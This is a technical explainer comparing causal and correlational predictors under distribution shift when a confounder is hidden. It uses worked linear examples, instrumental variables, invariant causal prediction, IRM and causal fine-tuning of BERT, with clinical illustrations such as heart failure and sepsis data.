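# Causal and correlational predictors under distribution shift when confounders are hidden

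## Two ways to predict when a common cause is hidden

A predictive model is fitted to data from one population and usually applied to another. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, took records of heart failure patients from five studies, deleted every patient's age, and trained models on four of the studies to predict three-year survival in the fifth. In these records, age is correlated with survival and also with blood pressure and body mass index, which stayed in the data. A model fitted to the remaining variables will therefore give blood pressure a weight that combines its effect on survival with the information it carries about the missing age.

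Someone building such a model can try to keep only the effect of blood pressure, which gives a causal predictor. They can also keep everything that lowers the training error, including what blood pressure indicates about age, which gives a correlational predictor. Suppose the next hospital gives all its patients a drug that lowers blood pressure. The patients are as old as before, so the correlational predictor makes errors because its weight on blood pressure partly stands for age. But if the next hospital is much like the old ones, ignoring the link between blood pressure and age discards useful information with no benefit.

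Age is a hidden confounder here, an unmeasured variable that affects both an input and the outcome. We write H for the hidden confounder, X for the inputs (also called covariates) and Y for the outcome.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A structural causal model makes the distinction exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, which say how the variable gets its value from its direct causes and from random noise. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, use a model that comes down to three equations:

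```
H = noise
X = g(H, noise)
Y = f(X) + h(H, noise)
```

The function f is called the causal function because it describes what X does to Y. H is a confounder because it appears in the equations for both X and Y.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention do(X = x) sets X to the value x by replacing the equation for X with X = x. H keeps its old distribution, and the equation for Y still holds.

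The causal predictor is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set X to x. The correlational predictor is E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases where X turned out to be x. These differ because the cases where X turned out to be x have unrepresentative values of H, which has its own effect on Y. If a high H tends to push X up, for example, cases with a high X will mostly have a high H, whereas setting X directly removes this link between H and X.

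An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a day. Predictors can be compared by their risk in an environment, which is their expected squared error there. A distribution shift is a difference between the training population and the population where the model is used. Bellot and van der Schaar assume that all environments share the same equations and differ only in the distributions of the noise. Christiansen and colleagues also allow interventions to change an equation.

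The correlational predictor is the conditional mean, and no other function of X has a lower expected squared error on the training population. Most machine learning aims to estimate it by default. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) fits a model by minimizing the average error on the pooled training data, and ordinary least squares is ERM with a linear model and squared error.

### A model with numbers

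Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, give an example small enough to work out by hand:

```
A = +1 or -1, with equal chance
H = noise
X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise
```

Each noise term is a separate standard normal variable. A is a measured label, such as which of two batches a sample came from. It moves X up or down, and nothing else in the model causes it. A variable like this is called an anchor variable. Anchor regression, a compromise between the two predictors, uses it.

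If we set X to x, the last equation becomes Y = x + 2H + noise. H and the noise both have mean zero, so the mean of Y is x and the causal coefficient is 1.

The least-squares coefficient is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. A, H and the noise each contribute 1 to the variance of X, so it is 3. The covariance of X and Y is the variance of X plus twice the covariance of X and H, or 3 + 2 = 5. The coefficient is therefore 5/3, or about 1.67.

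The extra 2/3 comes from the information X carries about H. A regression of H on X has slope 1/3 (their covariance is 1 and the variance of X is 3), so each additional unit of X goes with a third of a unit of H on average. H enters Y with weight 2, which makes the contribution 2/3. This improves predictions of Y on the training population. The causal predictor leaves an error of 2H + noise, which has variance 5, while the least-squares line has risk 11/3, about 3.67.

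The correct prediction for Y when X is 3 depends on how X got that value. Among training cases where X came out at 3, H averages about 1 and Y averages about 5. If someone sets X to 3, H averages 0 and Y averages 3.

Because A takes only two values, the exact conditional mean E[Y | X = x] is slightly curved. It equals 2x − tanh(x/2), which is 1.54 at x = 1 and 5.09 at x = 3. The least-squares line, which gives 1.67 and 5 at those points, is close enough to use as the correlational predictor.

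The slope of 5/3 also depends on this particular population. If all the data came from a single batch, A would be constant and the variance of X would drop to 2. X would then track H more closely, with H rising by half a unit on average for each unit of X. The slope would be 2, while the causal coefficient would still be 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues get the same slope of 2 by removing the part of the variation that A explains.

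### Why choosing only causes is not enough

A causal-features model drops every input that does not cause the outcome and fits an ordinary regression on the rest. When a confounder is hidden, this model differs from the causal predictor. In the numerical model, X is the only input and it causes Y, so there is nothing to drop. The causal-features model is therefore the regression above, with slope 5/3, which is still confounded.

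Choosing different inputs cannot change the coefficient from 5/3 to the causal value of 1, but an experiment that sets X would recover that value. We can also recover it using the variable A, which shifts X, is unrelated to H, and affects Y only through X. The covariances of A with Y and with X are both 1, and dividing the first by the second gives the causal coefficient, 1. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Christiansen and colleagues point out that without an instrument, the data do not generally determine the causal function when there is a single input, the equations are linear and the noise is normal. Many different pairs of causal effect and confounding would produce the same distribution of data.

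Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write out the general reason, which in the notation used here (for a hidden variable with discrete values h) is:

```
P_e(Y | X) = sum over h of  P(Y | X, h) × P_e(h | X)
```

The subscript e marks what depends on the environment. Y can respond to X and H together in the same way everywhere, but the distribution of H given X depends on the hospital or state, and a regression on X alone averages over H using that distribution. So a regression that uses only causes of Y can still change from place to place. An experiment that restricts a regression to causal inputs therefore tests the causal-features model, and provides little evidence about the causal predictor unless the experimenters have dealt with the confounding some other way.

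### Proxies

So far the hidden confounder has distorted the weight on a genuine cause. It can also make a non-cause worth using. A measured variable that does not cause the outcome but carries information about the hidden confounder is a proxy, with the letter Z. Zuo and Wang have a running example which, with the letters changed to match, reads:

```
Y = X + H + noise
Z = H - X + noise
```

X, H and the noise terms are independent standard normals. H does not affect X here, so a regression of Y on X alone gives the correct causal weight, 1, with a risk of 2. Intervening on Z would not change Y, so the causal predictor gives Z no weight. But the best prediction from both inputs is 1.5X + 0.5Z, which lowers the risk to 1.5. Z helps because Z + X equals H plus noise, so the two inputs together give information about H. The effect of X on Y is still 1, but the weight on X rises to 1.5 because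 the extra 0.5 cancels the X term in 0.5Z.

Proxies are common in medicine. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives the example of yellow fingers, which do no harm themselves but are stained by smoking. The time of day when a clinician orders a test is a less obvious proxy. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and compared how well three-year survival could be predicted from a laboratory test's result and from when and how often clinicians ordered it. The timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of 174 tests. Ordering a blood test at an odd hour presumably has little effect on three-year survival, but it probably reflects a clinician's worry that nobody recorded in a form a model could use.

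A non-cause can also be predictive because the outcome causes it, as when lung cancer causes weight loss. Such inputs raise similar problems even without a hidden confounder, since their association with the disease can change while the disease stays the same.

### Where a shift can act

A shift in a structural causal model has to enter through one of the equations, so we can list the places where it could enter. The middle column below uses the numerical model with a proxy Z added. The right-hand column uses the earlier heart failure example, in which age is unrecorded, but now with a record of whether each patient draws a pension.

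| Where the shift acts | What changes in the equations | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | X = 1.8 + H + noise | A new drug lowers every patient's blood pressure by the same amount |
| Hidden confounder | H has mean 1 instead of 0 | The new hospital's patients are older |
| Link from confounder to input | H enters X with another weight, or drops out | Doctors now treat older patients more aggressively, and blood pressure no longer rises with age |
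| Proxy | Z gets extra noise, or a new relation to H | The new country has a later pension age |
| Outcome | Y = X + 2H − 1 + noise | A better treatment changes survival at every blood pressure and age |

The shift of 1.8 in the first row comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues. This shift and a change in the link both alter the equation for X, but they affect the confounding differently. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-preserving if H still contributes to X exactly as before, and confounding-removing if the intervention makes X independent of H, as a randomized experiment would.

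*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a hypothetical example of a shift in the hidden variable. A model that predicts heart disease from inputs such as obesity is trained on the general population, then used at a rehabilitation center full of recent smokers. Because smoking wasn't recorded, the relation between obesity and heart disease looks different there. If smoking had been recorded and nothing else unmeasured differed, the probability of heart disease given both obesity and smoking would be the same in both places.

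Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, using stylized numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two hospitals use a risk flag based on lactate, a blood measurement. True sepsis status is unrecorded and drives both the flag and death within 30 days. At both hospitals, the flag is wrong for 10% of patients, and mortality is 80% with sepsis and 20% without. The hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, with 30% of patients having it at the first and 70% at the second. As a result, 79% of flagged patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 95% at the second, and flagged patients die at rates of 67.6% and 77.3%.

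Proxies in hospital data could easily be disturbed, because much of the record depends on local routine. *I-SPEC* (2020) simulates this in intensive-care data by making deaths correlate with morning lab measurements at one hospital, with night measurements at another, and with neither at a third. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) represents such changes as an extra variable in the causal graph, with an arrow to whatever the change affects. In its lung cancer example, that variable is the screening policy, and its only arrow goes to weight loss. Under the policy, people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked get a scan, and everyone else waits for symptoms.

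Much of machine learning classifies shifts differently, by what changes in the observed data. A change in the distribution of X is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of Y is label shift, and a change in Y given X is concept shift. These names are less helpful when a confounder is hidden. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) observes that a change in a variable affecting both X and Y can produce all three at once. Even a shift that acts directly only on the inputs can change Y given X. When X becomes 1.8 + H + noise, the average of Y among cases where X is 3 falls from 5.09 to 4.2, because an X of 3 is now weaker evidence that H is high, but the average of Y when X is set to 3 is still 3.

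One fact about the world can also act in several places. Reddy and colleagues consider the prediction of who receives food stamps, a US benefit for poor households, in states other than those that supplied the training data. Each state has its own eligibility rules, which looks like a shift on the outcome. But unmeasured state economic policy may influence household income too, and then it is a hidden confounder. (That candidate came from GPT-4o, a language model which they asked for possible confounders, so it is a plausible guess rather than a finding.)

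Bellot and van der Schaar wrote in 2022 that when a confounder is hidden, the causal predictor and the correlational one are "both optimal in different regimes", depending on which part of the system has changed. That leaves open how large a shift must be before one predicts better than the other, which regime real hospitals and states are in, and whether anyone can tell before the model is deployed.

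## The case for the causal predictor: protection against any change in the inputs

Some prediction problems are about changing an input. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, quote the statistician David Cox, who asked in 2001 how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect the annual incidence of cancer in the United States. Patients who have many X-rays are presumably sicker than those who have few, so a regression of cancer on X-rays would probably exaggerate the effect of the cut. The causal predictor is the right predictor for this question almost by definition. Its advocates make the bolder claim that it is also safer when nobody plans an intervention and the inputs merely differ between populations.

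The argument for the causal predictor is that the equation for the outcome describes a mechanism. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) write in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that we expect a causal mechanism to be a property of the physical world that does not depend on what we feed into it. A new drug may change how many patients have high blood pressure, but it should not change how high blood pressure affects the heart. The association between blood pressure and an unrecorded age can change, because it depends on how doctors treated older patients where the data came from.

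Without hidden confounders, an ordinary regression is enough to use this idea. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that a regression on such an invariant set of inputs has the smallest maximum risk over all populations that share the invariant relation. These always include a population where the remaining inputs add no information about Y, and no predictor can do better than the regression there. With a hidden confounder, the regression on direct causes is no longer stable, so the argument must concern the causal function itself.

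### The worst-case theorem

Christiansen and colleagues prove a version that allows hidden confounders and nonlinear functions. The outcome is Y = f(X) + U, where U is the combined contribution of H and the noise and has mean zero. The theorem assumes this additive form, and it assumes that the equation for Y and the distributions of H and the noise in Y stay the same. Interventions may otherwise change the inputs in any way.

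Let g be any predictor. Its error is f(X) − g(X) + U, and squaring and averaging gives

```
risk of g = E[(f(X) - g(X))²] + E[U²] + 2 E[U (f(X) - g(X))]
```

If g is the causal function f, the first and third terms are zero, so the causal predictor has risk E[U²] under every intervention. For other predictors the third term can be negative. The correlational predictor has lower risk on the training data because it differs from f in a way that cancels part of U.

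If an intervention removes the confounding, so that X is independent of H, the third term is zero for every g, and no predictor can have a risk below E[U²]. If the set of possible shifts contains such an intervention, every predictor has a maximum risk of at least E[U²]. The causal predictor's risk never exceeds E[U²], so it is worst-case optimal.

Suppose a hospital began to assign a blood pressure drug by lottery, and the drug overrode every other influence on blood pressure. This would be the one intervention the theorem requires. If every possible shift preserves the confounding, the theorem does not apply, because X still carries information about H that can improve predictions. For linear models, Christiansen and colleagues reach the same conclusion under a different condition. They show that if the shifts can be arbitrarily large in every direction, the causal function is the only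 worst-case optimal predictor, whether or not any shift removes the confounding.

This protection depends on the assumption that U is added. If high blood pressure were more dangerous for older patients, the causal predictor would make larger errors at some blood pressures than at others, so its risk would change with the inputs.

### Shifting the input in the numerical model

Suppose that the new population follows the numerical model except that X = t + H + noise, where t is a fixed shift. If the prediction is bX, the error is

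```
(1 - b)t + (3 - b)H + (1 - b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)
```

H and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1, so

```
risk = (1 - b)²t² + (3 - b)² + (1 - b)² + 1
```

The causal coefficient, b = 1, has risk 5 for every t. The least-squares coefficient, b = 5/3, has risk 3.22 + 0.44t², which equals the 3.67 found earlier on the training data, where t is +1 or −1. Protection against changes in t therefore means accepting a higher risk, 5, on the training data.

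The two predictors have equal risk when t is 2 or −2. X has a standard deviation of 1.73 in training, so its mean has to move by more than about 1.15 standard deviations before the causal predictor does better. The shift of 1.8 that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use is slightly too small, and at that shift some coefficients between 1 and 5/3 have lower risk than either predictor. At t = 5, least squares has risk 14.33.

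A shift in the mean is a mild test, however, because it leaves the link between H and X intact. The theorem also covers interventions that change that link.

| Equation for X in the new population | Causal risk | Least-squares risk |
|---|---|---|
| A + H + noise (as in training) | 5 | 3.67 |
| 1.8 + H + noise | 5 | 4.66 |
| 3 + H + noise | 5 | 7.22 |
| Set at random, with the training mean and variance | 5 | 6.33 |
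| A − H + noise | 5 | 9 |

In the last row, the sign of the link is reversed, as it might be if doctors began to treat older patients so aggressively that blood pressure fell with age. X has the same distribution as in training, because H is as likely to be positive as negative. Someone who monitored only the inputs would see no change while the least-squares risk rose from 3.67 to 9. I think this is a better argument for the causal predictor than very large shifts in the mean, because a change in the link can increase the least-squares predictor's error whatever the size of X.

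In a related result, Christiansen and colleagues show that the training data are compatible with H having any scale, since nobody measured H. If an intervention sets X to a multiple of H, X could therefore be enormous, and every coefficient except the causal one could have an arbitrarily large risk.

### Inputs outside the training range

The theorem is about the true function f, but a model has to learn f from data. If the training patients had systolic blood pressures between 90 and 180, the data contain no direct evidence about a patient at 210. A linear model extends its line to that value. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f is assumed only to be continuous, no method can guarantee good worst-case performance beyond the training range, even if f is known exactly within it.

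Restrictions on f and on the new inputs can limit the risk outside the training range. If the slope of f never exceeds K and the new inputs lie at most a distance d outside the range, two functions that agree at the edge of the range can differ by at most 2Kd. If all the interventions also remove confounding, a predictor that is correct within the range has a worst-case risk at most 4K²d² above the best possible. An estimator called NILE instead assumes that f continues as a straight line outside the range. The protection against "any change in the inputs" therefore applies within the training range, and outside it only as far as an assumption about the shape of f allows.

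### Estimating the causal coefficient when H is hidden

In the numerical model, the batch label A is an instrument, so dividing two covariances gave the causal coefficient. Two-stage least squares, the standard method for instruments in linear models, gives the same coefficient using two regressions.

The first stage regresses X on A. X averages 1 in one batch and −1 in the other, so the slope is 1 and the fitted values equal A. They contain only the part of X that came from the batch, which H does not influence. The second stage regresses Y on the fitted values. Because H averages zero in both batches, Y also averages 1 and −1, so the second slope is 1, the causal coefficient. Only the estimation uses the batch label, so the predictor can be applied to a new population without one.

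The method depends heavily on A affecting Y only through X. If A also added 0.5A to Y directly, perhaps because the devices that measured Y were calibrated differently in the two batches, the estimate would be 1.5. If A also moved X by only 0.1 instead of 1, the estimate would be 6, because the second stage divides the direct effect by 0.1. Economists call an instrument with so little influence on X a weak instrument.

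Even with a valid instrument, two-stage least squares can give erratic estimates in small samples. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, presents PULSE, which combines two-stage and ordinary least squares. It puts just enough weight on the instrument for the prediction errors to pass a test that they are uncorrelated with it. In simulations with weak instruments, its estimates had a lower mean squared error than those of competing methods. But Jakobsen stresses that inferring a causal effect from observational data always requires some causal assumptions that the data cannot refute.

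Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a method that needs no instrument when H affects many inputs. Suppose 100 inputs each equal H plus independent noise, and H enters Y with weight 2 as before. Least squares then gets each coefficient wrong by only about 0.02, compared with 1 with a single such input. Estimation is harder when the inputs outnumber the patients. Their procedure first shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary together most, because H affects those directions most, and then fits a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This recovers the individual causal coefficients under certain conditions.

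Small errors in the coefficients of ordinary least squares can add up to a large prediction error. If all 100 inputs rise by t together, the prediction is off by almost 2t.

### Searching for relations that stay the same

Often there is no obvious instrument, but the data come from several hospitals or periods. If causal relations stay the same while others change, comparing these environments might reveal which relations are causal.

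Peters and colleagues turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It regresses Y on every subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same across environments. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed. If the true direct causes satisfy the invariance assumption, the procedure can guarantee with 95% probability that everything it keeps is a cause. Users need to know that nothing intervened on Y or on a hidden confounder, but they don't need to know what else differed between the environments.

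This approach needs inputs that could themselves be causes, which pixels in a photograph are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that learns to tell cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels in deserts, and then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The paper's method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns a representation (a set of features computed from the inputs) for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. In practice, it minimizes the usual training error plus a penalty that grows when rescaling the predictions would lower the error in some environment.

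The paper's first example shows the kind of relation the method is designed to find. An input X1 causes Y, which causes a second input X2. The noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives X1 a weight of 0.09 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second, with nearly all the remaining weight on X2. A regression on X1 alone captures the causal relation, and its weight is stable at 1 in both environments.

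### Why hidden confounding breaks the search

Suppose that at two hospitals Y = X + 2H + noise, as before, and X = H + noise. If the noise in X has variance 1 at the first hospital and 3 at the second, the slopes from regressing Y on X are 2 and 1.5. The effect of X is 1 at both, but a search for stable regressions would reject X because its slope changes. The causal function is not the best predictor at either hospital, so a search for a predictor that is optimal everywhere will not find it.

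Bellot and van der Schaar ran a simulation of this kind. The input X2 caused the outcome Y with a weight of 1, and X1 was an effect of Y, so its causal weight was 0. A hidden confounder affected both X2 and Y and had the same distribution in both environments. ERM gave X1 a weight of 0.91 and X2 a weight of −1.02, and IRM gave them weights of 0.75 and −0.76. Both methods gave X2, the only input that causes Y, a weight with the wrong sign.

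Arjovsky and colleagues also included a ten-dimensional hidden confounder in half of their simulations, and IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in every setup. These results do not really conflict with the other simulation, where IRM was also slightly closer to the truth than ERM. An estimate can be more accurate than ERM's and still be far from the causal predictor.

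There is a fix for the two hospitals above. Peters and colleagues point out that although the regression changes, the causal residual Y − X = 2H + noise has the same distribution at both hospitals. One can therefore search for coefficients that leave the residuals unchanged, without requiring the residuals to be independent of X. Here only the coefficient 1 passes. The search is computationally expensive with many inputs. It also requires the environment to be independent of H. (Bellot and van der Schaar relax a different invariance, which belongs with the compromise methods.)

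That last requirement is the serious one. Suppose instead that the noise in X has variance 1 at both hospitals, but H has variance 1 at the first and 4 at the second. The causal residual now has variance 5 at one hospital and 17 at the other, so the search rejects the true coefficient. It accepts 3, because Y − 3X contains no H at all:

```
Y - 3X = (noise in Y) - 2(noise in X)
```

The coefficient 3 is further from the causal value than the least-squares coefficient is. The risk of using it when X shifts by t is 5 + 4t², which is higher than the causal predictor's risk for any t other than zero. Two-stage least squares also returns 3 instead of the causal value if the hospitals differ in the average of H and an analyst uses the hospital label as an instrument, because raising H by one unit raises X by 1 and Y by 3.

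Real environments will often fail this requirement. For instance, the five studies in the heart failure records presumably recruited patients of different ages, so with age removed, the study label would be related to the hidden confounder. Invariant causal prediction tends to fail more safely than IRM. If no subset passes its tests, it returns no causes, which is unhelpful but makes no false claim, whereas IRM always returns a predictor.

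IRM also has problems when there is no hidden confounding. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that with too few environments IRM can rely on features whose relation to the outcome is unstable, and that in nonlinear problems it can fail unless the training environments nearly cover the possible ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the invariant predictor that does best in training can do poorly in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that no method can use data from the training environments to test whether an invariance will hold in a new one.

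### Causal fine-tuning of text models

In a more recent attempt, *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do not use multiple environments. They consider a language model that learns to classify reviews as positive or negative. If most of the Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, the model may learn to treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review. They assume that a hidden confounder keeps the same distribution while its influence on the text changes in some unknown way. They therefore propose treating the text as if it were independent of the confounder, which means aiming for the causal predictor.

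Observational data alone cannot identify that predictor, so the method adds strong assumptions about how the text represents its causes. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained language model next to the copy it is training, and uses the information the two copies share about a review as an estimate of the stable content. A separate component summarizes low-level features of the words, which are more likely to reflect the source. To make a prediction, the method combines the review's estimated stable content with low-level features from other reviews in the same batch, repeats this 20 times and averages the results. The review's own low-level features then have little direct influence on its prediction.

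Yu and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, with 5,000 training reviews per class. In one experiment, they inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" that matched the sentiment 90% of the time in training, then lowered that percentage in the test data. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing would score about 50. Weight averaging, a general technique, averages the model's parameters over several points in training and makes no causal assumptions.

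| Agreement in test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.39 | 91.26 | 90.59 |
| 70% | 78.05 | 80.34 | 80.32 |
| 50% | 64.75 | 69.63 | 70.08 |
| 30% | 51.36 | 58.59 | 59.68 |
| 10% | 37.78 | 47.41 | 49.22 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this predictor does slightly worse when nothing changes and increasingly better as the association weakens and reverses, as the theory predicts. But its score falls by 41 points, whereas a predictor that ignored the inserted strings would score roughly the same in every row. At 10% agreement, it does no better than guessing.

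Much of the gain may also have little to do with causality, since weight averaging achieves most of it. In another experiment with common words such as "and" and "the" as the misleading signal, weight averaging scored higher than causal fine-tuning at the largest shift, with 59.75 against 56.40 on Amazon reviews and 62.92 against 58.40 on Yelp reviews. When the injected signal was four or eight times stronger, causal fine-tuning scored higher on the Amazon reviews, by about one point or less at the largest shift. One check does support the authors' explanation. When they replaced the frozen copy with a second view from the fine-tuned model, the gain disappeared, and the score at 10% agreement was 37.24.

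The paper acknowledges that all of these shifts were artificial. It also reports that ordinary fine-tuning caught up on this task with enough training data.

### If real shifts are bounded

The main objection to the causal predictor is that it protects against shifts that rarely happen. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that in practice perturbations are "seldom arbitrarily large", and that a guarantee against all of them sacrifices too much accuracy on ordinary data. In their model, least squares is worst-case optimal if X shifts by at most 1 in either direction. Someone who knows that the shifts will stay in that range has no reason to choose the causal predictor, with a risk of 5, over least squares, with a risk of 3.67.

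But people rarely know the range of shifts in advance. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor optimized for an assumed set of shifts is at least as good as the causal predictor in the worst case, provided that the real shifts lie within that set. If they don't, the optimized predictor can be worse. You can't tell from two training batches with shifts of +1 and −1 whether a third will have a shift of 5. Compared with the causal predictor, least squares lowers the risk by 1.33 if the new batch resembles the old ones and raises it by 9.33 if the shift is 5.

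In some cases, the causal predictor also does better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a model without hidden confounding in which one input is an effect of the outcome, and the strength of that effect varies at random between populations. If the strength averages zero, a regression on the causes alone has a lower average risk in new populations than a regression on all the inputs. If the average is not zero, this is still true once the strength varies enough.

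In the numerical model, the better predictor on average depends on how common large shifts are. If every new batch shifts X by either 1 or 5, least squares has the lower average risk as long as fewer than one batch in eight shifts it by 5. A hospital that will use a predictor only once, and cannot tell which shift it will face, might still reasonably prefer the causal predictor's risk of 5 to a small chance of 14.33 with least squares. But it would need to be confident that the shift will be in the inputs, because the causal predictor's guarantee no longer holds if the hidden confounder has changed.

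## The case for using every correlation: the inputs carry information about the hidden cause

Suppose the next hospital differs from the old ones only in having older patients. Blood pressure still rises with age in the same way, so the new patients have higher blood pressure on average. The correlational predictor lowers its survival estimates by more than the effect of blood pressure alone would justify, because its weight on blood pressure partly reflects age. This extra reduction is in the right direction because the patients are older. The causal predictor adjusts only for the effect of higher blood pressure on the heart, not for the patients' age.

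Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, which they admit is simplified. Someone predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, using data from two periods that differ in humidity. Humidity affects both temperature and rentals, but nobody measured it. Since humidity has already changed once, it is worth having a predictor that still works when it changes again.

The case for the correlational predictor is that the hidden cause affects the inputs, so they carry information about it. In a new population where no outcomes have been observed yet, the inputs may be the only source of that information.

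### A shift in the mean of the hidden confounder

Let the mean of H in the numerical model move from 0 to s, with everything else as in training:

```
H = s + noise
X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise
```

The error of the prediction bX is the same as for a shift in X, with A in place of t:

```
(1 - b)A + (3 - b)H + (1 - b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)
```

The average of H² is now 1 + s², while A and the two noise terms still have mean zero and variance 1. So

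```
risk = 2(1 - b)² + (3 - b)²(1 + s²) + 1
```

The causal coefficient, b = 1, has risk 5 + 4s². The least-squares coefficient, b = 5/3, has risk 3.67 + 1.78s². Least squares has the lower risk at every s, and the gap grows with the shift. At s = 2, the risk is 21 for the causal coefficient and 10.78 for least squares.

When H rises by 1, X rises by 1 and Y rises by 3. The causal prediction rises by only 1, so it is too low by 2. The least-squares prediction rises by 1.67, so it is too low by 1.33, an error one third smaller. A regression of H on X also explains one third of the variance in H in the training data. These two fractions are equal in any linear model with a single hidden confounder, provided that the outcome affects none of the inputs.

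The correction can therefore be almost complete when H affects many inputs. With 100 inputs that each equal H plus independent noise, a regression on all of them explains 99% of the variance in H. If H shifts by s, the causal prediction is off by 2s and the least-squares prediction by about 0.02s. The same least-squares coefficients gave an error of almost 2t when all 100 inputs rose by t and H did not change.

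A second hidden confounder can spoil this result. In heart failure patients, age and a stronger heart might both raise blood pressure, but age raises the risk of death and a stronger heart lowers it. A small model of this is

```
X = H1 + H2 + noise
Y = X + 2(H1) - H2 + noise
```

Least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.33, because on balance a high X goes with a high Y. If the mean of H2 rises by s, the mean of X also rises by s, but the mean of Y does not change because the two effects of H2 on Y cancel. The causal prediction is then too high by s on average and the least-squares prediction by 1.33s, so least squares has the higher risk once s exceeds about 0.65. The advantage of least squares at every s therefore depends on the input indicating the hidden variable that shifted.

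### The opposite of a shift in the inputs

Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same point with a variant of their model in which the batch label A acts on H instead of on X:

```
H = A + noise
X = H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise
```

In the new population, H = t + noise. The exact causal effect of X on Y, which is 1, is assumed to be known from an oracle or earlier experiments, so estimation error does not affect the result. At every value of t, the causal effect gives worse predictions than least squares, anchor regression, and the regression that first removes the variation A explains.

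The causal coefficient still has risk 5 + 4t². The least-squares coefficient is now 2.33 because the batches add to the variation in H. Its risk is 3.22 + 0.44t². The regression that removes the variation from A has coefficient 2 and risk 3 + t².

Using the batch label as an instrument here would give a coefficient of 3, as with the two hospitals that differed in H. This is a bad estimate of the causal effect, but predicting with it gives a risk of 5 for every t, because H cancels. The next table compares a shift in H with a shift in X of the same size, where X = t + H + noise and H has mean zero.

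| Coefficient on X | Risk if X shifts by t | Risk if H shifts by t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 5 | 5 + 4t² |
| 2 | 3 + t² | 3 + t² |
| 3 | 5 + 4t² | 5 |

The causal coefficient is worst-case optimal if X can shift by any amount. If H can instead shift by any amount, the worst-case optimal coefficient is 3, which is on the opposite side of the least-squares coefficient from the causal one. Moving from least squares toward the causal coefficient therefore makes predictions less robust to changes in the hidden confounder. The theorem in favor of the causal predictor avoids this problem by assuming that the distribution of H stays the same.

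### Changes in the spread of H and in its links

A shift in the mean of H is the most favorable case for least squares, because X remains just as informative about H. Other changes affect how informative X is about H, or how strongly H affects the outcome. The table goes back to the original numerical model, where A acts on X, and shows results with one thing changed at a time.

| Change from training | Causal risk | Least-squares risk | Least squares has the lower risk |
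|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of H becomes s | 5 + 4s² | 3.67 + 1.78s² | Always |
| Variance of H becomes v | 1 + 4v | 1.89 + 1.78v | If v is above 0.4 |
| Weight of H in X becomes k | 5 | 1.89 + (2 − 0.67k)² | If k is between about 0.35 and 5.65 |
| Weight of H in Y becomes c | 1 + c² | 1.89 + (c − 0.67)² | If c is above 1 |
| Constant d added to Y | 5 + d² | 3.67 + d² | Always |

In training, the variance of H is 1. If it falls to zero, everyone has the same H and X carries no information about it, so the extra weight on X only adds error. The causal risk is then 1 and the least-squares risk 1.89. If the variance rises to 4, the causal risk is 17 and the least-squares risk 9. Least squares can do only slightly worse than the causal predictor when the variance falls, but much better when it rises, partly because both predictors have small errors when H varies little.

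Both risks depend on the mean s and variance v of H only through v + s², and least squares has the lower risk if this sum exceeds 0.4. In a clinic where all the patients are the same age, v is 0. If that age is the training average, the causal predictor does better. But if it is one standard deviation above the average, s is 1 and the risks are the same as in training, 5 for the causal predictor and 3.67 for least squares.

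A change in the link from H to X is more dangerous. To get the formula, replace the equation for X with X = A + kH + noise, so that the error of bX becomes

```
(1 - b)A + (2 + (1 - b)k)H + (1 - b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)
```

The causal coefficient removes k from this expression, so its risk stays at 5. For least squares, the weight on H is 2 − 0.67k, with k = 1 in training. Least squares has the lower risk until the link weakens to about a third of its training strength. Its risk is 5.89 at k = 0 and 9 at k = −1, the reversed link considered earlier. A moderately stronger link lowers the risk, to 1.89 at k = 3, but when the link is more than about 5.65 times as strong as in training, the correction for H is so large that least squares again has the higher risk.

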